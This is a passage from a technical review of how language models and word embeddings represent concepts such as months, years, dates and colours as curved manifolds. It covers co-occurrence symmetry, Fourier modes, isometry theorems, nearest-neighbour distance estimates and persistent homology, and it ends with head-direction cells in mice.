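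The curve for the years also has small kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that those years do not co-occur with their neighbours as other years do, which weakly breaks the symmetry.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the test on months of the year with a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, 17 million words. They replaced each month-to-month entry of *M* with the average over all pairs of months the same distance apart. These averages explained 87 per cent of the variation in the original entries, so the symmetry is a good approximation but not exact. The first four principal components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96 per month, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

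They also extend the theory to other symmetries. On a sphere, the counterparts of waves are called spherical harmonics. The three slowest place each point on an ordinary sphere, and faster ones add ripples. Earlier researchers had reported that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and also found the faster harmonics in five of the seven models. The evidence that text is the source is weaker here. They kept only the four of 24 astronomy books in which co-occurrence tracked position in the sky, and the match in those books was much looser than in the language model (an average cosine of 0.55 against 0.92). They argue from simulations that a match this loose is about what one would expect from so little text.

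### Reading a date from a curve

The waves also explain why linear probes can recover years and map coordinates from curved representations. A linear probe for the time of year approximates a straight ramp, from −1 at the start of the calendar to 1 at the end, with a weighted sum of sines and cosines. With a limited number of components, the best approximation is the first few terms of the ramp's Fourier series, and the error is the sum of the missing higher-frequency terms.

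Karkada and colleagues prove that when a probe uses *r* principal components to decode a one-dimensional concept, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/*r*. Two components leave 39 per cent of the variance unexplained, ten leave 11 per cent and a hundred leave about 1 per cent. For a concept with *D* dimensions, the error falls as *r* to the power −1/*D*, so on a map, where *D* is 2, halving the error takes four times as many components. The proof covers only periodic concepts, but when the researchers decoded the years 1900 to 2020, which form an open curve, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate.

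An accurate linear probe is poor evidence that a model represents a quantity along a straight line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count from a weighted sum of activations with an *R*² of 0.985, even though the counts follow a rippled curve through six dimensions.

### Removing the months from each other's company

Embeddings can arrange the months in a circle even without data on how often the months co-occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues set *M* to zero for every pair of months, as if the months were unrelated, and left the rest of the 25,000-word matrix alone. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted month-to-month values.

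Words other than the month names also carry information about the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Both words, like many others, depend on an unstated variable, the time of year. The researchers model this by giving each word a preferred season around which its frequency rises and falls. Any two such words then co-occur at a rate that depends only on the gap between their preferred seasons, so the whole seasonal vocabulary has the same symmetry as the months.

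The circle is robust because many words are seasonal. With *N* seasonal words, the eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave and the gap between it and the next eigenvalue are both proportional to *N*. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries of the matrix, none larger than 2 in size, so it can't move any eigenvalue by more than 24, however large the vocabulary is. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, an eigenvector can turn by at most roughly the size of the change divided by the gap, so the turn approaches zero as *N* grows.

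The small number of dimensions also matters. An embedding with one dimension per word can reproduce the whole matrix, including the deleted entries, but one with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns, which include the seasonal waves.

A second experiment supports the explanation. Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the month pairs, and recovered the order of the months. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not work. Adding more words to the months improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than random ones.

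The ablation shows that the circle does not depend on the months' own co-occurrences. The circle may still depend on seasonal statistics, since the ablation left almost all of them in place.

### Correlated features in a compressed network

Word2vec learns dot products that match how often words co-occur, so it's not very surprising that its vectors reflect the statistics of the text. The month circle that Prieto and colleagues found is more surprising, because their network only had to reconstruct lists of words, which doesn't require related words to have similar vectors.

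Their explanation is that interference between features, which earlier work on superposition treated as noise, can help when the features are correlated. If "December" is in a passage, "Christmas" probably is too, so interference from "December" usually makes the reading of "Christmas" more accurate. The interference from all twelve months nearly cancels, so a passage that lists every month does not produce a false reading of "Christmas".

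Whether a network arranges features according to their correlations depends on how many dimensions it has. In a small experiment with twelve features correlated around a circle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it switched to pairs of opposite vectors and filtered out the interference. With twelve, each feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others, and the features no longer formed a circle.

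Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours the circular arrangement. Filtering out interference requires a vector of length about 1 for each feature, so the total squared length is roughly the number of features. Exploiting the correlations requires a total equal only to the number of dimensions, which is ten times smaller for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions.

Different groups of words lose their structure at different network sizes. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the network, the months became perpendicular to one another while the first ten Roman numerals still lay in an ordered curve. A month circle in this kind of network is thus evidence both of seasonal correlations in the data and of too little space to represent the months in perpendicular directions.

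### From word embeddings to language models

Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings, but for language models they show only a close resemblance. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, trace much the same curves for months and years as the embeddings. Tokenization also affects the activations. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the American states, the researchers left out Gemma's strongest component because it tracked whether a state's name has two tokens. They also chose the parameters of the theoretical map by eye. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that applying their theorems to activations "rests on an empirical premise".

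A language model can also use context, which a fixed embedding cannot. Because "may" is usually a verb, word embeddings place May away from the other months, so Karkada and colleagues excluded it when computing the principal components. Given only the word "May", Gemma also placed it off the circle in every layer. When the words "The month of the year is" came first, May moved back towards the circle over successive layers. Co-occurrence counts may account for where May starts, but the theory does not describe how context corrects its position.

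The geometry depends on the architecture as well as the statistics of the training data. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, then tried to read a number's last digit from its embedding with a linear classifier. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) scored 85, while an LSTM, an older design, scored at chance. The LSTM's embeddings had a stronger wave with a period of ten than the transformer's, but variation among numbers sharing a last digit obscured it. At least for numbers, this counts against Karkada and colleagues' suggestion that such geometry is largely independent of architecture.

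The theory derives positions for words but leaves open whether the points between them mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) revisited the ring of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted a day's activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. This weakens the evidence from Engels and colleagues that a phrase like "very late on Tuesday" occupies a meaningful point between two days.

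### Why symmetry cannot explain uneven spacing

The symmetry does not explain dilation, the uneven spacing seen in the years and the character counts. If the dot product of two words depends only on their separation, their distance does too, so neighbouring years must all be equally far apart. Keeping only a few components can disturb the spacing near the ends of an open curve. But each component is symmetric or antisymmetric about the middle, so the spacing at the early end must mirror the spacing at the late end. In GPT-2 small, recent years are more spread out than early ones, which requires a break in the symmetry.

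The symmetry may hold for a different coordinate. Suppose the years 10 and 20 years ago were as closely associated in text as the years 100 and 200 years ago. Co-occurrence would then depend on differences in the logarithm of a year's age, and the curve would be evenly spaced in that logarithm. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports a logarithmic code for years in language models, and *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports one for how far into the future a text refers. But Karkada and colleagues got a good fit to Wikipedia with plain differences in years, so the logarithmic pattern may not be present in the text itself.

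Another possibility is that common values get more space. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that the frequency of a number *n* falls roughly as *n* to the power −0.77. A system with limited capacity preserves the most information by spacing out the common values, and when frequencies fall in about this way, the best spacing is roughly logarithmic. Cacioli found that in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, logarithmic spacing fitted the distances between numbers, durations and lengths better than even spacing in all 16 layers of the main analysis.

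That study did not retrain a model on text with different frequencies, so the link is a correlation. The theory of Karkada and colleagues does not cover this link either, because dividing by *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ removes the effect of how common each word is. If Cacioli is right, dilation requires both a statistical property of the text and a limit on capacity.

### Rival explanations or two routes

The statistical account and Gurnee and colleagues' capacity account differ on where the similarities come from and on whether the ripples depend on a shortage of dimensions. In the statistical account, the ripples are present even if the embedding has unlimited dimensions, whereas in the capacity account they are what remains of the desired similarity pattern after it is compressed into a few dimensions.

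Ringing helps to separate the two effects. An exponential similarity falls steadily with distance, so an embedding that reproduces it in full has ripples but no ringing. Cutting the calendar example in the table to six dimensions still produces no ringing. If the correlation faded over less than three weeks instead of six months, the same cut would produce clear ringing. Strong ringing is therefore a sign of a narrow similarity pattern in too few dimensions, though the narrowness could come from the text or the task.

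Global structure does not seem to require a shortage of dimensions. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise which points in a graph are directly linked. The points' embeddings came to reflect how many links apart they were, even for pairs that never appeared together in training, although the models could have stored the links as a lookup table. This happened even without a constraint on dimensions, and even when the geometric solution was no more compact than the table. In a simpler two-layer model, the researchers trace the effect to training's tendency to favour the strongest eigenvectors, but they leave the cause in deep models open.

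Some curves fit only one of the accounts. Word2vec has no later layers that have to distinguish March from April, so its month circle must come from the text. The character count has no word of its own, so the network has to compute its curve because no table of word pairs can supply it. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face also learn circles, even in Prieto and colleagues' version, where no two numbers were correlated. Accuracy was 94 per cent when they kept only the circular part of the embeddings and 3 per cent when they removed it.

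Fu and colleagues demonstrated both routes experimentally for numbers. They replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, which removed all co-occurrence patterns but preserved the overall frequencies. The embeddings still contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but the linear classifiers' accuracy fell to chance, so usable structure depended on co-occurrence in the text. They then trained models on addition alone, and usable structure appeared when the numbers were long enough to span several tokens. The structure for months in a large language model could have arisen by either route or both, since the training text is full of seasonal patterns and some questions require counting forward from a date.

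## When distance between activations matches distance between concepts

A circle of months may have the months in order but space them unevenly. Modell and colleagues prove a theorem about when length along a feature manifold is proportional to distance in the concept, so that a day or a year takes up the same length everywhere. They test it on years, dates and colours. The theorem holds, but the tests support it less strongly than their correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 suggest.

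### Two hypotheses and a theorem

In this theory, a feature is a metric space, which is a set of values *Z* with a distance *d* between any two of them. A feature that is either present or absent has a single value. A hierarchical feature has separate values, with *d* measured along the branches of a tree. For the dates of the year, *Z* is a circle and *d* is the number of days between two dates, going the shorter way round the calendar. Because the distance is part of the definition, years with even spacing and years with logarithmic spacing are different features, even though they have the same topology.

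Under Hypothesis 1, the continuous match from the first section, the network represents each value *z* by its own vector *φ*(*z*) of length 1, and *φ* is continuous. If *Z* is also compact (loosely, closed and bounded), *φ* is a homeomorphism.

Hypothesis 2 deals with distance. For any two values closer together than some threshold,

cos(*φ*(*z*), *φ*(*z*′)) = *g*(*d*(*z*, *z*′)²),

where *g* is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The same *g* has to work on every part of the manifold. Beyond the threshold, similarity can do anything, including the ringing described earlier.

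By Theorem 1, if both hypotheses hold, any path of finite length in *Z* corresponds to a path on the manifold that is *c* times as long, where *c* = √(−2*g*′(0)). Even without knowing *g*, one can therefore conclude that shortest paths in *Z* correspond to shortest paths on the manifold, and that the feature and its manifold are isometric up to the scale *c*.

The proof starts from the link between straight-line distance and cosine similarity for two vectors *v* and *v*′ of length 1:

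|*v* − *v*′|² = 2 − 2cos(*v*, *v*′) = 2 − 2*g*(*d*²).

Every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so *g*(0) = 1. For small *d*, *g*(*d*²) is close to 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², so |*v* − *v*′|² is close to −2*g*′(0)*d*². This makes |*v* − *v*′| close to *cd*, where *c* = √(−2*g*′(0)). If we divide a path of length *L* into *n* equal steps, the error in each step is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)². The total error is then at most a constant times *L*²/*n*, which goes to zero as *n* grows. The sum of the step lengths approaches the length of the path on the manifold, so that length is *cL*.

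We can check this on the bent loop of months from the first section. Two months separated by an angle *θ* (in radians) have a cosine of 0.8 cos *θ* + 0.2 cos 2*θ*, which is close to 1 − 0.8*θ*² when *θ* is small. So *g*′(0) is −0.8 and *c* is √1.6, or 1.26, which matches the ratio of on-manifold distances we found earlier. On a plain circle, *g*′(0) is −0.5 and *c* is 1.

Most of the empirical content is in Hypothesis 2, which assumes that short straight-line distances between activations are proportional to short distances in the concept, with the same constant everywhere. The theorem shows that these short distances add up, so length along the curve is also proportional to distance in the concept, however much the curve twists.

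Hypothesis 2 also assumes more than isometry requires. Since the same function *g* has to fit everywhere, the curve has to bend by the same amount at every point, as the Fourier curves in the last two sections do. Months evenly spaced around an oval would be isometric to the calendar but would violate Hypothesis 2, because an oval bends more sharply at its ends.

### Years, dates and colours

The activations for the years 1900 to 1999 came from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Modell and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate the year from everything else in the activations, following Engels and colleagues, and rescaled the resulting vectors to length 1. The vectors for dates and colours were 3,072-dimensional embeddings from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which was given phrases such as "1st January" and sentences that named an object's colour. To estimate on-manifold distance, the researchers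 linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points along these links.

They first checked the order of the years along the curve, measured from 1900. The Kendall rank correlation with the true order was 0.97, so only about 1.5 per cent of pairs of years were in the wrong order. The Spearman rank correlation was over 0.99. This is good evidence that the years lie in sequence along a single curve, as Hypothesis 1 predicts for a time line.

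The manifold was not isometric to ordinary time, however, because recent years were further apart on it than early ones. If the years had been evenly spaced, a plot of on-manifold distance against |*x* − *y*|, the number of years between *x* and *y*, would have been a straight line, but the plot showed no regular linear relationship.

The researchers then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. With this coordinate, the Pearson correlation between on-manifold distance and distance in the feature was 0.99. The order of the years is the same in both versions, so a purely topological test could not have distinguished them.

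The logarithm spaces later years much farther apart than earlier ones. The stretch from 1900 to 1910 has length log(119/109), or 0.088, while the stretch from 1989 to 1999 has length log(30/20), or 0.405, which is 4.6 times as long. The midpoint of the curve falls in 1970, so the last three decades of the century take up as much of it as the first seven.

| Feature | Distance tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
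| Years, GPT-2 small | Years apart | Not isometric |
| Years, GPT-2 small | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Correlation of 0.99 |
| Dates, text embeddings | Days apart around the calendar | Correlation of 0.97 |
| Colours, text embeddings | Angle around the colour wheel | "Weakly plausible" |

Dates passed the test with the circular distance that the researchers first proposed. For dates far apart, cosine similarity did not match this distance well, but that is consistent with the theory because Hypothesis 2 applies only to nearby values.

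The result for colours may be weaker because the researchers treated colour as one-dimensional. They removed washed-out and very bright colours, but the rest still varied in saturation and lightness as well as hue. Two colours with the same hue can therefore be apart in the embeddings even though they are at the same point on the colour wheel.

### A logarithm chosen after the first test failed

Any curve that has finite length and doesn't cross itself is isometric to an interval, because we can label each point with its distance along the curve from one end. A closed loop is isometric to a circle for the same reason. The years would therefore be isometric to some one-dimensional space however unevenly they were spaced in GPT-2's activation space, so a one-dimensional test is informative only if the researcher specifies the coordinate in advance.

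Modell and colleagues openly report that the coordinate chosen in advance for the years did not match the distances between activations. They chose the logarithm after seeing which years were too far apart, and they tested it on the same hundred years. But the logarithm is a simple formula, and they set its one adjustable number, 2019, from outside information instead of fitting it to the data. This makes the agreement more impressive than if they had fitted a flexible curve.

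A correlation of 0.99 does not show that the logarithm is the right formula, though. If the logarithmic coordinate were exactly right, its distances across all pairs of years from 1900 to 1999 would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with the plain number of years apart, and about 0.98 with distances based on the square root of (2019 − year). Coordinates that stretch recent years clearly fit the data better, but many formulas do that. The result for dates calls for similar caution, because a correlation of 0.97 is compatible with a fair amount of uneven spacing.

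Evidence from other models makes some kind of logarithmic scale more credible. *The Other Mind* reports an experiment in which 12 language models rated the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. In most models, the best predictor of the ratings was distance on a logarithmic scale measured outwards from 2025. It did better than distance on a logarithmic scale of the year number, which is nearly linear over this range.

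The reference year is less certain. *The Other Mind* fixes it at 2025 for the main analysis, but its separate estimates range from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. The stretch from 1989 to 1999 would be 6.8 times as long as the stretch from 1900 to 1910 with a reference year of 2010, but only 3.9 times as long with 2025. These ratings come from the models' answers, so they don't directly measure length in activation space.

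Distances between numbers in language models' activations also seem to fit a logarithmic scale, as AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reported in *Number Representations in LLMs*. That paper appeared three months before the work on years and made a logarithm a reasonable guess for years too. However, years get further apart as they approach the present, whereas numbers get closer together as they grow. A network that represented 1999 as an ordinary number would therefore space the years in the opposite way, so GPT-2's curve must reflect something about dates.

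In another study of numbers, linear probes predicted plain values better than logarithms. Cacioli argues that this finding only appears to conflict with Cacioli's own results. As the last section explained, a linear probe can recover plain values from a bent curve, so its success doesn't necessarily show how the numbers are spaced.

### Choosing the candidates beforehand

Researchers can avoid choosing a coordinate after the fact by listing candidates and scoring them all on new data. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) does this with seven distances, including linear, logarithmic and circular distances and one that makes all distinct values equally far apart. For each candidate, the method looks for a linear projection of the activations, here to three dimensions, in which straight-line distances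 match the candidate as closely as possible. It then measures the mismatch on held-out examples.

In most models, dates came out as circular and durations as logarithmic. The candidates' scores were often so close that the researchers needed many rounds of resampling to rank them. They also warn that the durations they tested were logarithmically spaced, so a model that recorded only their order and placed them at equal intervals would appear to use a logarithm. *Time in the Residual Stream* addresses this problem for time horizons from one day to 500 years by testing the logarithm against alternatives that include a formula based only on rank order.

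The distance that best matched the activations also changed with the question. Tiblias and colleagues gave models sentences about several people's birthdays and examined the activations at the end of the prompt. The dates formed a circle when the prompt asked who was oldest, and separate clusters when it asked who was born in spring. There may be no single distance between 10 March and 10 May for the activations to match. Calendar distance suits some questions, while others depend only on whether two dates fall in the same season.

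These scores test whether a later layer could recover the candidate geometry with weighted sums. They don't test isometry in the sense of Theorem 1, because the projection can stretch some directions and discard others. For example, the bent loop of months would score perfectly as a plain circle, since the projection could drop the two dimensions that bend it.

### Curvature constrains surfaces

Surfaces are harder to fit after the fact because, unlike curves, they can have intrinsic curvature, which is curvature that can be detected by measuring distances within the surface. On a flat plane, a circle of radius *r* has circumference 2π*r*, but on a sphere of radius *R*, with *r* measured along the surface, the circumference is only 2π*R* sin(*r*/*R*). An isometry preserves all these distances, so no relabelling of latitude and longitude can make a sphere isometric to a flat map.

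A test of this kind can distinguish a sphere from a plane only if the places cover a large enough region. For a circle of radius 2,000 kilometres on the Earth, which covers much of the mainland United States, the circumference is only 1.6 per cent shorter than it would be on a plane. For a circle that reaches from the pole to the equator, it is 36 per cent shorter. Cities around the world are therefore a much better test than places within one country.

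Tiblias and colleagues compared how well different shapes fit the representations of world cities in three small language models, and a sphere fit best in all three. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the sphere scored 2.29 and the next-best shape 2.12 (higher is better). They measured straight-line distances after a fitted projection, so the result is evidence that a globe can be read from the models' activations, but it does not establish that distances along the surface in activation space match distances on the Earth.

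Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studies places in the United States and the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, but does not test for isometry. The definition has changed as well. A concept is now only a topological space, with no distance attached. Instead, Modell describes the manifold by the functions of a value that a weighted sum of activations can recover:

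*φ*(*z*) = *u*₁*f*₁(*z*) + *u*₂*f*₂(*z*) + … + *u*ₐ*f*ₐ(*z*).

Each *f* is a function such as "how far north" or "in Texas or not", and each *u* is the direction in activation space that represents it. If the directions are perpendicular, the squared straight-line distance between two places is the sum of |*u*|²(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z*′))² over all the functions. Two places are therefore far apart if they have very different values for functions with a large |*u*|, which are the ones the network makes easy to read.

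After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, many of the functions for places pick out individual states, and the functions for release dates separate the decades. Crossing a state border can therefore add distance that isn't on an ordinary map. This kind of distance could be useful to the network even if no simple formula in miles or years matches it.

### How discarding components can create a match

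The text embeddings matched the calendar and the colour wheel only after Modell and colleagues projected them onto their first few principal components. The years needed no projection because the sparse autoencoder had already reduced them to a few dimensions. If the statistical theory of Karkada and colleagues is right, the projection may create the isometry, rather than reveal existing distances by removing other information. Neither paper makes this argument, which combines formulas from both.

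In the statistical theory, the similarity of two dates falls exponentially with the separation Δ between them. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is then

|*v* − *v*′|² = 2 − 2exp(−Δ/*σ*) ≈ 2Δ/*σ* when Δ is small.

The squared distance is proportional to the separation, but Hypothesis 2 requires it to be proportional to the square of the separation. Written in the form of Hypothesis 2, the function is *g*(*s*) = exp(−√*s*/*σ*). The theorem does not apply because *g*′(0) is not finite.

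The curve is also infinitely long. If a stretch of the calendar of length ℓ is divided into *n* steps, each step has a straight-line length of about √(2ℓ/(*nσ*)), so the total is about √(2ℓ*n*/*σ*), which grows without limit as *n* increases. With *σ* = 1 on a calendar that runs from −1 to 1, a path through all 365 dates is 5.8 times as long as a path through 12 evenly spaced months. On a plain circle, it would be only 1 per cent longer.

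The Fourier modes show where the extra length comes from. Mode *k* goes around its circle *k* times a year, with the radius *a*ₖ = √(2*σ*/(1 + *σ*²π²*k*²)) from the last section, so the squared speed of the whole curve is

Σ π²*k*²*a*ₖ².

For large *k*, each term in the squared speed is close to 2/*σ*, so the sum grows without bound. This happens even though the fast modes have tiny radii and account for little of the variance.

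If we keep only the first *K* modes, the sum is finite. Each mode moves around its circle at a constant speed, so the combined speed is also constant. The truncated curve therefore satisfies Hypothesis 2 exactly and is isometric to the calendar. Its scale is roughly √(2*K*/*σ*), which depends on how many modes we keep. The table gives the result for *σ* = 1.

| Modes kept | Dimensions | Share of variance | Length of the loop, relative to one mode |
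|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 59% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 82% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 90% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 99% | 10.5 |

On-manifold distance would correlate perfectly with days apart for any of these numbers of modes. On this account, the correlation of 0.97 for dates is roughly what we would expect from any embedding with seasonal word statistics and a few components. It would not show that the model has a natural unit of length for a day. Comparing the lengths of two such curves, such as curves from different layers or models, would also be meaningless unless both curves were computed from the same modes.

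The argument doesn't apply to the years, because it relies on a symmetry that cannot produce a curve stretched at only one end, as the last section explained.

How serious the problem is for dates depends on how similarity behaves at very short separations, and the evidence doesn't settle this. Karkada and colleagues found that the exponential fits the co-occurrence of different months very well but fails for the co-occurrence of a month with itself, where the separation is zero. So we can't tell from the data on months whether similarity has a sharp or a rounded peak at zero.

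In the same paper's model of seasonal words, each word's frequency varies smoothly over the year, so the similarity function has a rounded peak. Near its peak, such a function falls with the square of the separation, as Hypothesis 2 requires, and the full curve has a finite length. Rounding the exponential's peak over just a few days would be enough to give it both properties and would hardly change the similarities between months.

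The full embeddings of the 365 dates could help show whether similarity has a sharp or a rounded peak. If the peak is sharp, the straight-line distance between dates two days apart should be 1.4 times the distance between dates one day apart. If it is rounded over more than a few days, the distance should be almost twice as large. Random variation between dates would add a constant to every squared distance, so a researcher would have to estimate and subtract it first. The comparison would also have to use all 3,072 dimensions, because keeping only the first few components would round off even a sharp peak.

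## Measuring shape and distance from samples of activations

A researcher studying the circle of months has a finite sample of activation vectors, perhaps one average for each month, and has to infer the curve between them. Several methods do this without assuming a particular shape, while others test a shape chosen in advance. Almost all of them, including the tests of topology, start from straight-line distances between activations, so unusual distances can lead to wrong conclusions about shape.

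The five-dimensional embedding in the section on ripples is a good test case. Its twelve points, one for each month, form a single closed loop, but opposite months are closer together (1.31) than months a quarter turn apart (1.49).

### Principal component plots

A principal component plot shows each activation's position along the first two or three directions of greatest variance. In the test case, the first two components account for 55 per cent of the variance, and the plot shows a perfect circle. January and July are on opposite sides of the circle, although in the full activation space only four months are closer to January than July is.

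A plot can also hide the feature when something else varies more. When Gupta and colleagues added clock times to sentences about weekdays, the first component mostly tracked the time, and the ring of weekdays lay in the second and third. A plot of the first two would have shown the ring from the side. Averaging over clock times for each day would solve this, but it would also hide any activations that fall between two days.

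### Nearest-neighbour graphs

Modell and colleagues estimated distances along the manifold with a nearest-neighbour graph. They linked each activation to its *k* nearest neighbours, then measured the shortest route between two activations along the links. The Isomap algorithm uses these distances to lay the points out in a few dimensions.

The result depends on *k*. If *k* is too small, the graph can break into separate pieces with no route between them. If it is too large, some links cut across the space between distant parts of the curve. In the test case, the true distance from January to July along the curve is 4.22.

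| Neighbours per month | Months linked to January | Shortest route to July | Share of true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | February, December | 4.06 | 96% |
| 4 | Also March, November | 3.62 | 86% |
| 5 | Also July | 1.31 | 31% |

The fifth neighbour creates a short circuit. Researchers can look for one by repeating the estimate with several values of *k*, since a short circuit usually makes some distances drop suddenly. Including more values of the concept also makes short circuits less likely. With all 365 dates on the same curve, each date would need more than 130 neighbours before a link crossed to the far side.

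The ratio of on-manifold distance to straight-line distance measures how much a curve winds. *Time in the Residual Stream* calls this ratio tortuosity and computes it between the two ends of a fitted curve at each layer. Between January and July, the ratio is 1.6 on a plain circle and 3.2 in the test case.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1 even if it bends through five dimensions of activation space. A common way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count a point's neighbours within a given radius, as in Robinson and colleagues' test of tokens, and measure how the count grows with the radius. On a curve, doubling the radius should double the count.

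The estimated dimension depends on the radius. With 365 dates placed on the curve in five-dimensional space, doubling the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the number of neighbours from 16 to 34, which gives a dimension of about 1.1. Doubling it from 0.68 to 1.36 raises the number from 60 to 192, which gives about 1.7, because the larger ball reaches the far side of the loop. At very small radii, noise dominates and the estimate rises again. Twelve months are too sparse a sample for any radius to avoid both problems.

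Even a correct estimate of 1 doesn't distinguish a loop from an open curve.

### Persistent homology on months and weekdays

Persistent homology uses a table of distances between points to count the pieces, loops and cavities in a point cloud at every scale. For a chosen distance *ε*, it joins every pair of points no more than *ε* apart and fills in every triangle whose three sides are all present, along with the corresponding shapes in higher dimensions. It then increases *ε* and records when each piece, loop or cavity appears and disappears. *TIPS* (2026), which applies the method to the tokens of a question, calls this growing structure a Vietoris–Rips filtration. The output is a barcode, in which each bar shows the range of *ε* over which one piece, loop or cavity exists. The numbers of pieces, loops and cavities at a given *ε* are the Betti numbers *β*₀, *β*₁ and *β*₂.

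Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form twelve separate pieces until *ε* reaches 0.52, when neighbouring points join to form one piece with one loop. Linking points two and three steps apart doesn't change this. At 1.73, points four steps apart join, so January, May and September form a filled triangle that covers the centre, and the loop disappears.

The seven days of the week, placed on the same circle, form a loop at a distance of 0.87. No three of them are evenly spaced, and the smallest triangle that covers the centre has a side three steps long, so the loop lasts until the distance reaches 1.95. This is 2.2 times the distance at which the loop appears, compared with 3.3 times for the months. With fewer values, a loop is harder to distinguish from one that arises by chance in the sample.

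Researchers usually treat long bars as real and short ones as noise, but even perfect data can produce misleading bars. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (2015) proves that as *ε* grows, the structure built from a complete circle takes on the topology of spheres of dimension 3, 5, 7 and so on. Evenly spaced samples can also produce even-dimensional spheres. The twelve-point circle has three apparent cavities when *ε* is between 1.73 and 1.93, even though a circle encloses no cavity.

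### How distance can mislead a test of topology

In the five-dimensional embedding, the links appear in a different order.

| Distance | New links | Loops at this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | Months one step apart | 1 |
| 1.21 | Two steps apart | 1 |
| 1.31 | Six steps apart | 7 |
| 1.39 | Five steps apart | 1 |
| 1.49 | Three steps apart | 0 |

At a distance of 1.31, six links connect opposite months across the ring. None of them completes a triangle, so each adds a loop. A researcher who looked only at this distance would report seven loops instead of one.

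At 1.39, links five steps apart fill the gaps between the crossing links and turn them into a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist. The calendar loop is the edge of this strip, which goes around twice while the centre line goes around once. Loops are counted modulo a prime number, and the choice of prime determines whether the calendar loop lasts past 1.39. Modulo 2, going around twice counts as zero, so the calendar loop's bar ends at 1.39 and a different loop, the centre line, lasts from 1.31 to 1.49. Modulo 3, the calendar loop lasts until 1.49.

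*Sliding Windows and Persistence* (2013) found the same dependence in curves built from a slow wave and one twice as fast. *Twisty Takens* (2018) gives a rule of avoiding primes that divide *k* when a slow wave is combined with one *k* times as fast. Feature manifolds with strong ripples contain such waves, so the calculation is worth repeating with at least two primes.

The problem in the test case comes from ringing strong enough to bring opposite months close together. The bent loop of months in the first section doesn't have this problem. Distance still increases with separation there, and the calendar loop lasts from 0.64 to 1.73, almost as long as on a plain circle. In the test case, replacing straight-line distances with distances along a graph that links each point to its two nearest neighbours gives a single loop from 0.68 to 2.71. With five neighbours, the links across the ring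 return.

### Noise in thousands of dimensions

Independent noise tends to increase the distances between activations, and the effect grows with the number of dimensions. If each of *D* coordinates has noise with standard deviation *σ*, the expected squared distance between two activations increases by 2*Dσ*². With 4,096 dimensions and a *σ* of 0.02, the increase is 3.28, while the largest squared distance on a circle of radius 1 is 4. The loop of twelve months would then last from about 1.88 to 2.51 instead of from 0.52 to 1.73. Averaging 100 independent examples per month would bring the range back to about 0.55 to 1.74.

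*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) attributes persistent homology's failures in high dimensions to distances becoming more alike. It recommends replacing straight-line distance with a graph distance such as effective resistance. Effective resistance treats the graph's links as electrical resistors, so two points are close if many short routes connect them. A single accidental link usually changes this distance less than it changes the length of the shortest route.

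Keeping only a few principal components also removes noise, though it can remove the ripples too.

### A ring and a torus in the brain

Neuroscientists have used these methods to test predictions about topology that theorists made long before the recordings. Head-direction cells fire according to the direction an animal faces, so their joint activity should form a ring. In a 31-minute recording of 22 such cells in the thalamus of an awake mouse, a single loop persisted at distance scales from about 16 to 43, in units of the square root of the firing rate in hertz. A closed curve fitted through the activity and marked off at equal lengths closely matched the measured head angle, although the fit used no information about the mouse's behaviour. The ring therefore had the same topology as head direction and approximately preserved its distances. The ring remained during rapid-eye-movement (REM)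 sleep, but in deeper sleep the loop disappeared and the activity spread over a cone.

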